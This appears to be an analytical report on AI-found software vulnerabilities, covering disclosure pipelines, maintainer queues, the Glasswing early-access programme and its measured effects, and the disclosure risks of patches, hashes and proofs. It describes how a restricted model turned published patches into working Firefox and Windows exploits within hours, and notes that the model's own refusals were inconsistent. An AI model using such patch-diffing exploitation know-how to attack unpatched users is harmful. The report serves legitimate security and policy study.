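| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without the same independent check | 3,225 |
| All reports | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

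Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report. That is probably true, but review probably isn't what limits repairs. Reviewers have confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic has reported after review. Some of these are duplicates or were already known, and Anthropic says it hasn't reported the rest because of limited capacity. Nearly 4,500 reported flaws have no known patch. Reports went out about eight times as fast as known patches came in, so faster review would mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue. In the terms of Faghani's queue model, the number of findings worth acting on exceeds the rate of repair.

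The count of 629 may understate safety because Anthropic cannot spot every silent fix, or overstate it because a patch counts once the maintainers have released it, even if few users have installed it. The outside tally of 217 fixes that Poireault reported is much lower, perhaps partly because Anthropic's count includes fixes without an advisory. Even Anthropic has trouble keeping track. According to its *About this dashboard*, three of the totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of Anthropic's own.

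Deadlines have slipped too. VulnCheck noted in June that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without publication and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it was still holding overdue reports of high- and critical-severity flaws, but did not say how many, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. So far the first premise has held fairly well for organisations that repair their own code and poorly for much of open source. Anthropic must also either publish unfixed flaws or show maintainers that its deadlines can pass without consequence.

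### What maintainers face

The average project in Anthropic's programme received between seven and eight reports. This average understates the load on some projects, because the number of reports varied widely and Anthropic is only one of many finders. The public part of its list already contains 13 CVE numbers for wolfSSL and 12 for FreeRDP, a program for controlling a computer remotely.

Worthless reports had already led some recipients to change their rules. The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January to remove the incentive to send worthless ones. In March, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google would no longer take AI-generated submissions to its reward programme for open-source software. Many of those submissions described attacks that could not happen or bugs that hardly mattered. The more accurate reports that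 followed can mean more work, because a correct report calls for a patch, tests, a release and often an advisory, while a maintainer can close a bogus one after a short check.

An organisation with enough staff may even prefer volume to careful checking. When Anthropic reported its first Firefox flaw to Mozilla, three Anthropic researchers validated the bug one after another. By the time they finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, without checking each finding. It later fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview. Few open-source projects have enough staff to handle reports this way.

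Companies that pay outsiders to report bugs have changed what they pay for. Google cut its standard rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser because AI had made long, low-value reports easy to produce, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). It still expected its total payments for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws in widely used open-source software, temporarily stopped taking submissions. Google now prefers a short report with little more than a way to reproduce the bug, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

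The surge also affects the CVE catalogue. By November Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE numbers and 503 identifiers from a separate advisory system on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. One finding may have both, and at least one wolfSSL finding has two CVE numbers. Administrators who rely on these identifiers have to work out which entries describe the same flaw, and they may miss a fix that has no advisory. In June the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) described a planned amendment that would by law place the CVE programme inside CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, with a 15-member board and a modernisation plan. A July issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had begun to appoint organisations that can assign CVE numbers. That spreads the work, but the American and European sides will have to watch for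 duplicates.

### Proof, patches and pacing

The simplest remedy is to send maintainers less work with each finding. Anthropic attaches a candidate patch where it can, and OpenAI adds steps to reproduce the flaw or a demonstration of it. According to SecurityBrief, Google's guidance for companies that use AI agents goes further by requiring an agent to prove its finding in an isolated test system before a person looks at it. This saves reviewers' time but discards real flaws that the agent failed to demonstrate. An attached patch gives the maintainer a head start, as in the toy race, but a smaller one if it is wrong or doesn't suit the rest of the code. Other AI agents criticise the patches that Google's CodeMender tool writes, but a human still has to approve them, according to the company's *How we’re securing the AI frontier*.

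Finders can also limit how fast they report flaws, as some maintainers have asked Anthropic to do. Anthropic has committed to agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends many findings to one project. This protects the maintainers' time, but the flaws stay unfixed while they wait at Anthropic. The disclosure deadline starts when a flaw is reported, so the 827 confirmed flaws that Anthropic was holding back in May had no deadline. A 30-day deadline shortens the time a flaw stays open only if the finder reports it promptly.

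Money can speed up repairs, which pacing disclosures cannot do. Anthropic uses six outside firms for review and has a partnership with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers process reports. In June Anthropic announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes to users. It also offers eligible open-source maintainers and contributors a free six-month subscription to Claude Ultra. A subscription can help a maintainer write a patch, but someone who maintains a library in the evenings still needs time to check and release the patch.

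### Machine-readable evidence

*PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) proposes reporting each finding as a signed record that software can check. The record specifies which version of the program the finder tested, how to repeat the test and what happened. Other organisations then repeat the test on the vulnerable version, on a harmless control and, if there is one, on the repaired version. The strictest check passes only if the fault appears in the vulnerable version and in neither of the others. A person then approves one specific action, such as sending a particular text to particular recipients. Any material change to the evidence, the text or the recipients cancels the approval.

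Syed and Khan ran their program on 675 invented cases. It accepted all 25 valid cases and refused all 650 that contained a deliberate fault. When they switched off the rule that testers must come from different organisations, it accepted 50 of the faulty cases. They wrote both the rules and the cases, so the result confirms that the program applies its rules, but not that maintainers would repair bugs sooner.

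PHP2Shell is an attack that uses two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. PHP's developers fixed the flaws in October 2026. Researchers had used AI in their work on the attack. Amazon's cloud business saw attempts to exploit the flaws before they became public, but was unsure whether any had succeeded on real systems. Syed and Khan do not claim their system would have prevented this. It could save a maintainer from rebuilding the finder's test set-up, but it also requires more human approvals, and they concede that reviewers can become overloaded.

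### Shorter or longer embargoes

The case for a 30-day deadline is that others may find the flaw before day 90, but vendors may not be able to meet it. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page for 2026 listed 57 fixes by 3 November. Vendors had delivered 54 of them within 90 days but only 19 within 30. Six more reports had passed Project Zero's deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. Vendors tend to work to the deadline they have, so a shorter one would probably speed some of them up, as happened after 2014. If vendors had worked no faster, though, a 30-day deadline would have made two-thirds of the 57 fixed flaws public before a fix existed.

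Open-source maintainers were among the quickest on the list. FreeType, a library for displaying fonts, fixed its four flaws in four days or less, and the Linux kernel's developers fixed five in 7 to 31 days. Both projects had received only a handful of reports from Project Zero, so volunteers can be fast when they have few reports to handle. Fixes take longer to reach users. Of the 57 fixes, there were only 11 for which Project Zero could give a date when a user's device was known to be protected.

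Some repairs also need more time than a single deadline allows. Anthropic will agree to a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and for flaws in a technical standard. Several companies may have to change their products together to fix a flawed standard, and no single maintainer is responsible for fixing a flaw in the mathematics of encryption. A longer embargo also has drawbacks. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties because, in its experience, wider sharing under embargo increased the risk of leaks and slowed patches.

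### Duties to tell governments

Contracts can also keep a finding from people who need it. In May 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic relaxed its rules that month. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had been privately pressing for the same thing.

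Some laws require finders or vendors to notify the government. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that provides network products must report a flaw in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The rules also forbid anyone to pass an undisclosed flaw to organisations or individuals abroad, except to the product's own provider. Finders generally may not publish before a fix is available unless they have consulted the provider and informed the authorities, so a laboratory in China could not simply adopt Project Zero's deadline. An American laboratory that reports a flaw to a Chinese vendor must expect the Chinese government to know of it within two days, probably before a patch exists. Critics fear that state hackers could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

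The ministry has shown that it expects to hear about flaws early. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging library used worldwide, and told its maintainers. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the authorities.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a national response team and ENISA an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Most AI findings do not trigger this duty because nobody is known to be exploiting them. A provision that takes effect in December 2027 may affect open-source maintainers more. It requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component it uses to tell the component's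 maintainer and share any fix it has written. Maintainers will probably get more reports as a result, but more of them should include a patch from a company that has a commercial reason to make it work.

The American Vulnerabilities Equities Process binds federal agencies, not companies. When an agency learns of a flaw that is not publicly known, a board from several departments weighs whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for intelligence or police work. The charter, which the White House published in 2017, favours disclosure in most cases but allows agreements with partners to restrict it. A developer that writes directly to the maintainer does not need the board's decision. OpenAI's policy also allows it to inform CISA or similar bodies in other countries, in some circumstances instead of the maintainer. If OpenAI tells only the government, the maintainer's chance to repair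 the flaw depends on what the government does with the report.

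## Who got early access, and what followed

Companies that fixed their own code kept up with the flaws AI found much better than volunteers did, and Anthropic decided which companies could start early. The companies' experience is the best available test of the second premise, that defenders gain more from the findings than attackers do.

### Inside and outside Project Glasswing

The launch partners were six large makers of software, chips and cloud services (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Broadcom), three network and security companies (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic counted itself as the twelfth partner. All twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million for open-source security organisations. It also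 admitted more than 40 other organisations at the launch without naming them, though some early users, such as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, later identified themselves. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined.

Roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries followed in June, adding the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reported the first British entrant, and Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* mentions a few Indian ones without naming them. Oxide, a computer maker that publishes all the code it writes, joined later and uses Mythos 5.

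Firms in China and Russia could not join at any stage. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies with majority owners there, wherever those companies operate. Independent researchers, who search other companies' software for flaws and often earn rewards for finding them, could also use only public models. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, was not part of the programme either and said the programme left out many critical projects, according to the security company Liverton Security.

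### Thirteen firms with the model, 267 without

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used these exclusions to estimate the effect of access to Mythos Preview. He compared the twelve launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers, which had weaker AI models. Disclosures were rising in much of the industry, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect. His data cover all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026.

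If N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month, Mosk's model is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error,

where access is 1 for a Glasswing firm from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft always disclosing more than a router maker, and the month effect absorbs anything that changes disclosure at all firms by the same proportion. β then measures how much more the firms with access grew. It captures the effect of access only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

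Mosk tested that assumption with an event study, which estimates the gap between the two groups separately for each month. He measured the gap against February 2026, the last month before the launch partners had the model. Before February, it lay between −0.48 and 0.03, and Mosk found no statistically significant difference from February. It turned positive in March, when the partners were already trying out the model, and was between 0.48 and 1.06 after the June expansion. Mosk also ran a placebo test with the launch date set a year earlier and found no effect (β = −0.03). When he left out any one Glasswing firm, β stayed between 0.69 and 0.87. He also checked whether China had tightened its disclosure rules after the launch, which would have inflated the result, but found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws than before.

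The estimate for all flaws is β = 0.78. This means access more than doubled disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm per month.

| Flaws disclosed by Glasswing firms | Per firm and month before launch | Estimated growth relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2 | 2.2 times |
| High impact | 14.5 | 2.5 times |
| Usable remotely, without an account | 4.9 | 2.1 times |
| Memory errors, which AI finds most easily | 8.4 | 1.9 times |
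| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 15.5 | 2.1 times |

The extra flaws were therefore not mainly trivial, or only the kind detectable from a crash. They also don't appear to come from an old backlog. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, while the number of flaws that had waited more than three months hardly changed.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview

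Three of Mosk's own checks suggest that Mythos Preview had a smaller effect than the headline figure. In February, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that Chinese firms also could not use. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump starting that month, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to 0.49, or growth of about 63%, and the February jump was almost as large. The split is rough because the February jump also includes the partners' first finds with Mythos Preview in March.

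He also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Fortinet. Relative to these, the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew by only about 40%, and the result fell just short of the usual standard of significance on one of his two tests. This comparison had to stop in May, before the expansion, so it misses the months with the largest rises. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations that already had the model, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

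The third check is to separate the flaws by who found them. Before it got access, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found. Afterwards, it published 32. This eightfold rise is the most direct evidence that the model worked, but it makes up only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outsiders, who had no access, tripled. Public AI models probably helped many of these outsiders, though the records don't show whether they did.

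### Fixes that nobody can see

Disclosures doubled without slowing repairs, as far as public records show. Mosk examined 658 flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. Relative to other vendors, Glasswing firms were no slower to fix these flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass other developers' fixes on to users.

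Both measures leave out the flaws that a firm knows about but has not yet fixed. Anthropic reported in May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in a month, an average of over 200 each. Mosk estimates 36 extra disclosures per firm per month, counting flaws of every severity. The two groups of firms are not the same, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many partners had long queues of unfixed flaws. If so, large companies struggled to keep up just as open-source maintainers did, but outsiders could not see it.

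Mosk also has no data on how many users installed the fixes.

### Outside researchers moved on

Before April, outsiders had found about 18 of the 29 flaws that an average Glasswing firm disclosed each month. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with at least one flaw in 2024 and calculated what share of each researcher's finds that year were in Glasswing firms' code. Someone who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, relative to a researcher who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. These specialists were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month, so they had changed targets.

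The 57% drop is small in absolute terms because most researchers report very little in a typical month. Even for the 981 who had found most of their 2024 flaws in Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw per person every two years. Their reports on that code were already declining during 2025, as expected for a group selected for an unusually good 2024, so the launch may not explain the whole drop.

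The move spreads some of the benefit to firms without the model, but it could hurt the Glasswing firms later. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, distinguishes the stock of old flaws in long-lived code from the flow of new ones that arrives as software changes. Glasswing was good at clearing old flaws, while rewards for outsiders keep people looking for new ones. Old flaws had become cheap to find, with a thousand runs of Mythos Preview across OpenBSD's code costing less than $20,000 and producing several dozen findings. If vendors respond by cutting rewards, their own staff will have to catch more of the new flaws. So far there is little sign of a shortage of outside researchers, because newcomers more than replaced the specialists. Reports on Glasswing code by people who had received no credit in 2024 quadrupled.

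### Why the exploited share fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of Glasswing flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, even though disclosures doubled and attackers can read every advisory.

That fall could happen without any drop in attacks. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclosed two-thirds more flaws and attackers used none of the extra ones, attackers would still exploit about 6.5 a month, but the share would drop to 1.0%. This is close to what Mosk found. The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly while disclosures grew by at least two-thirds.

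Some of this dilution is almost automatic. Many flaws become public only because someone noticed an attack, but a model reading code finds flaws whether or not attackers are using them. Adding thousands of these flaws to the list is bound to lower the share that attackers were already using.

The result still supports the second premise, because it is evidence against the fear that publishing so many flaws would set off a wave of attacks. But the counts are small, so they rule out a doubling of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. The fall in the share is also fragile. Compared with Chinese firms, it is statistically significant over one month but not over three. Compared with the 26 large firms outside China, it is significant over three months but not over one. The Chinese comparison rests on only eight flaws that attackers exploited within three months, and the first evidence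 of attacks on Chinese products typically appears about half a year after publication. Mosk describes the decline as suggestive, not established.

He found no proof that defenders had caught flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. If they had, the number of zero-days in Glasswing products should fall, and so far it has not. Six months may be too short to tell, since these firms have only about four zero-days a month and attackers had probably prepared most of the recent ones before April.

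The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code did rise, by about two-thirds relative to the large firms outside China, in line with the rise in disclosures. A widely used scoring system also rated the new flaws as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. Attackers may have been too busy to exploit the new flaws, in which case they could still attack unpatched machines later. Mosk followed each flaw for at most three months.

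In Rescorla's terms, the study gives a rough idea of C_pub, the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and finds no sign that the extra disclosures raised it much. The study cannot be used to estimate p, the chance that attackers would have found the flaws anyway, and without p the defenders' gain is unknown. The second premise therefore passes the harm half of the test, at least for the first few months.

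### Access is not the same as findings

This evidence is all about companies that could use the model, and only some of it applies to findings-only release. The evidence about attackers applies fairly well, because they learn much the same from an advisory whoever ran the model. The evidence about defenders applies less well, because Glasswing firms searched code that their own engineers knew and could repair. Open-source maintainers who received only reports had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws by November. Even access may not help much where volunteers do the repairs. The Linux Foundation, the launch partner that hosts open-source projects, disclosed 9 flaws per month before the launch and 9.5 per month from June to September, although one organisation's figures are weak evidence.

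Access to the model also has uses that a list of its findings cannot replace. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. Partners also use it to check new code before release.

### What other counts add

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 large vendors and open-source projects. The total was about 1,550 in June 2026 and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the launch. Mosk's figures moved in the same direction. But Epoch's count has no comparison group and includes firms that were not launch partners, and part of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

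Later figures make it even harder to isolate Glasswing's effect. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows CVEs from all sources rising from 4,417 in February to 17,223 in November. OpenAI began a similar programme for trusted partners in May. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, averaged about 28 disclosures a month before the launch and more than 700 from June to September, a higher average than any launch partner's. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that forecasters at FIRST, an association of security response teams, attribute the surge partly to changes in how organisations report flaws.

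CVE counts can also greatly understate how many bugs a firm has fixed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company grouped 316 bugs in Firefox 150 under three CVE numbers. These included the 271 that it credits to Mythos Preview, of which it rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An attacker usually has to combine several bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defence, so a high rating does not mean that a bug was enough to take over a browser. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Mozilla also saw the model repeatedly try a type of attack that an earlier redesign had blocked.

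The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had not seen any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Well-funded attackers employ such researchers, so they could have found at least some of the 271, though they might never have looked in the right places.

Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Other leading models, run in the same way, found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" but usually stopped before proving that an attacker could use them. This fits Mosk's finding that part of the rise began with Opus 4.6, and suggests that firms without Mythos Preview could have made a good start with public models. Cloudflare also let the model write patches, a few of which fixed the bug but broke something else. It sensibly concluded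 that companies should limit the damage any single flaw can do instead of relying only on faster patching, though it sells products for that purpose.

### Whose software comes first

Many people object that a private company decided whose software would become safer first. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that Glasswing concentrates power in a company that the government barely regulates. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who said that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known program. Anthropic finds flaws, handles their disclosure and decides who may use the model. The Internet Governance Project points out that in bounty programmes, where outsiders sell the flaws they find, researchers, platforms and vendors divide the work.

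People who use an excluded firm's products bear the consequences but had no say in the decision. Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control imposed by a company. Anthropic's benchmark of 100 million people also favours firms with customers worldwide. An attack on the payment system of a country of five million could be a national disaster yet affect far fewer than 100 million people.

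One reply is that the benefits reach well beyond the partners, because a repair to Windows or Chrome protects anyone who installs it, including people in countries whose firms cannot join. But such a repair does not fix flaws in the code that an excluded phone or router maker writes itself.

The Internet Governance Project defends starting with large vendors on practical grounds. It argues that the main shortage is of people who can tell whether a repair is right. In tests on 63 real crashes, even the best AI agent wrote faulty patches that passed every automated check about a fifth of the time. Apple's engineers can judge a patch to Apple's operating system better than any outsider. By the same reasoning, however, Stenberg should have been among the first to get access for curl.

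There was also a good reason not to admit everyone, which was to keep Mythos Preview away from attackers. The partners' version lacked the extra safeguards of public models, and Cloudflare found the model's own refusals inconsistent. It refused to examine one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. The risk of misuse was a reason to restrict access, but it was not a reason to let Anthropic decide who got it.

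Many were also excluded only briefly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public on 9 June. The American export order soon interrupted that release, but Fable's successors are now on general sale, and Anthropic invites organisations on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page to seek access to the restricted version through its verification programmes. Independent researchers waited months, and Chinese and Russian firms are still waiting. The filters on the public models also stop most of the security work outsiders would want to do.

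Letting a government choose who gets access would make the choice more accountable, but not necessarily fairer. Under the June export order, some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access (Constantin 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders (Constantin 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Europeans had no more say in that decision than in Anthropic's. Liverton Security describes a longer-term proposal for an independent body with public and private members. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from those it turned down, which would answer much of the objection even if it chose the same partners.

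Releasing only the findings solves part of the problem, because a developer can send a report to a firm that it would never allow to use the model. A Chinese router maker could fix its product without using Claude, although the Chinese government would also learn of the flaw under the country's two-day rule. However, the developer would still choose whose code to scan.

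## What a patch, a proof or a warning gives away

The third premise is that a released finding does not give attackers the means of attack. Unless it holds, a developer cannot safely send findings to firms that are not allowed to use its model. Once a maintainer publishes a patch, anyone can study it, including people the developer would never have allowed to use the model. Finders have therefore looked for ways to give away less, such as releasing only a proof that they have a finding, or only a warning.

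### How a fix points to the flaw

As Willison found with OpenBSD, comparing a repaired program with the old version shows where the code changed and often what was wrong with it, so an attacker no longer has to search for the flaw. This also works for closed-source software such as Windows, because users receive both versions, but it is harder without the source code.

For a long time, turning a patch into an exploit was slow enough to give users weeks to update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw found in 2023, took about two weeks. Of 25 patched flaws that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

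Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic then measured how quickly AI models could do this work on recent patches. The table gives their results for Mythos Preview, counting the fastest of three attempts at each flaw.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws the model could trigger | 14 | 18 |
| Time to trigger the first | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to trigger all of these | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
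| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| How long users wait for the patch | Median of 19 days until release | 7 days until it reaches 90% of managed devices, 11 until a forced restart |

The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about twelve hours. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each in model use. The patch gap (the time between when a fix is published and when users install it) is therefore now much longer than a strong model needs to write an exploit, even for two products that update unusually fast.

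These times are a lower bound on how long a real attack would take. The Firefox tests covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, so an attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. Attackers also have to find victims, reach them and avoid detection, none of which Xiao and colleagues timed.

The restriction on Mythos Preview did make a difference. Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test, produced two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit, even with its safeguards switched off. In June, a patch was much less useful to an attacker with only public models than to one with Mythos Preview. That protection is weaker now that the public can use Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2. It depends on Anthropic's filters and on how soon other developers release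 equally strong models with weaker filters.

The test also casts doubt on the ratings that help administrators decide which updates to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had put in the lowest class. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings still reflect which flaws human attackers find worth exploiting.

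### What attackers have done with patches

Records of real attacks also show that defenders have less time than they used to, but they don't isolate attacks that started from a patch. The best-known series comes from Google's Mandiant, which estimates the average time from a patch to the first exploitation. The estimate was 63 days for 2018 and −1 day for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives −7 days for 2025.

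An average below zero means that many attacks began before there was a patch to study. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and three others 10 days after theirs, the average is −7.5 days, even though they may have used the patches to develop three of the four attacks. The fall since 2018 could therefore come from more zero-days, from attackers working faster from patches, or from both.

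The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from the security company Rapid7 uses a different measure, the time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. A listing reflects when the agency learned of an attack, which may be well after it started. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers used in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, but the exploited share was still only 0.8% of disclosures.

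So attackers leave most published patches alone, as far as anyone can tell. This fits Mosk's finding that the surge in disclosures by Glasswing firms brought no clear rise in exploited flaws. Taken literally, the third premise is false for patches, because a patch gives a capable attacker most of what an exploit requires. The harm has probably been limited so far because attackers have more patches than they can use. They will be able to use more of them if an exploit takes $2,000 and an afternoon to build.

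The game by Landolt and colleagues suggests that faster patching would help. Attackers in the game stop building exploits from patches once about 45% of all users install a patch each week after its release, so that everyone has it in about 16 days. The calibrated rate is 11% a week. Slowing the attackers' study of patches had little effect, because they could find flaws themselves almost as easily. This result may not carry over to the findings of a restricted model, since attackers without an equal model might never find those flaws without a patch to study.

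The number of patches matters too. The share of exploits that attackers built from patches peaked at 21% when the game had one flaw and at 54% when it had two, since an attacker could build an exploit from the patch for one flaw while working on the other. A developer whose findings lead to thousands of patches gives attackers many more chances to do this.

### Fixes that are public before users have them

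Open-source projects have an additional problem because developers usually add a fix to the public source code before releasing a new version of the program. In between, anyone can read the fix, but ordinary users can't yet install it. The median gap was 19 days for the Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied. They calculate that an attacker with Mythos Preview could have had a working exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the repaired Firefox 148.

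Mozilla has since begun releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. A project can also prepare a security fix in private and publish it together with the new version, but then fewer people can review and test it. Neither step closes the upstream patch gap for products that contain an open-source library.

Some maintainers describe a security fix as a routine change, hoping attackers will overlook it. This worked best when nobody had time to read every change to every project, but a language model can do that cheaply. Vague wording now mainly misleads users, who rely on the announcement, while attackers can read the code. The mildly worded advisory for the wolfSSL flaw had this drawback.

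### A hash that people could guess

Someone who wants to claim a finding without releasing it can publish a hash of the text, as Anthropic does for unpatched flaws. This won't keep the finding secret if outsiders can guess the text, because anyone can hash a guess and see whether it matches.

In November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive who knew of an unpublished Anthropic paper on encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, posted a hash of its title. According to *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026), Michael DeBono recovered the title with Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable, essentially by trying every plausible wording.

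A title is easy to guess from its hash because it is short and follows the conventions of its field. Suppose a title has ten variable parts and a model can suggest eight likely wordings for each. That makes 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible titles, and a single graphics card can hash them all within seconds. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it and keeping the string secret until the paper came out.

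Experts began drawing conclusions from the leaked title alone, and for a few hours it made the result look worse than it was. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, wrote that some of the main replacements for today's encryption were not really safe from quantum computers. Anthropic published the paper soon afterwards, and he then added that the effect on those systems might depend strongly on whether anyone could improve the method (Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

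Anthropic's hashes of software flaws are safer because they cover whole reports. But a short report in a standard format could also be guessed, especially by someone who already suspects a particular flaw and only wants to confirm it. A hash also doesn't show whether the text is true. Someone could even publish hashes of several contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

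### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces anyone who checks it that a statement is correct, without revealing anything beyond the statement. On 31 March 2026, Google's quantum computing group used one for a result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, software updates and most cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break this cryptography with Shor's algorithm, which has been known since the 1990s. No such computer exists yet, and how soon one could be built depends partly on how large it has to be.

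Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a key in minutes. That is nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The group had previously published such work in full. This time it withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations the computer would carry out, because replacing the cryptography will take years and a detailed design might help an attacker in the meantime.

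The group still wanted people to believe its estimates. If defenders overestimate what an attack requires, they may put off replacing their systems. A cryptocurrency's value also rests partly on public confidence, so Babbush and Neven (2026) argue in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that an unsupported estimate can itself amount to an attack.

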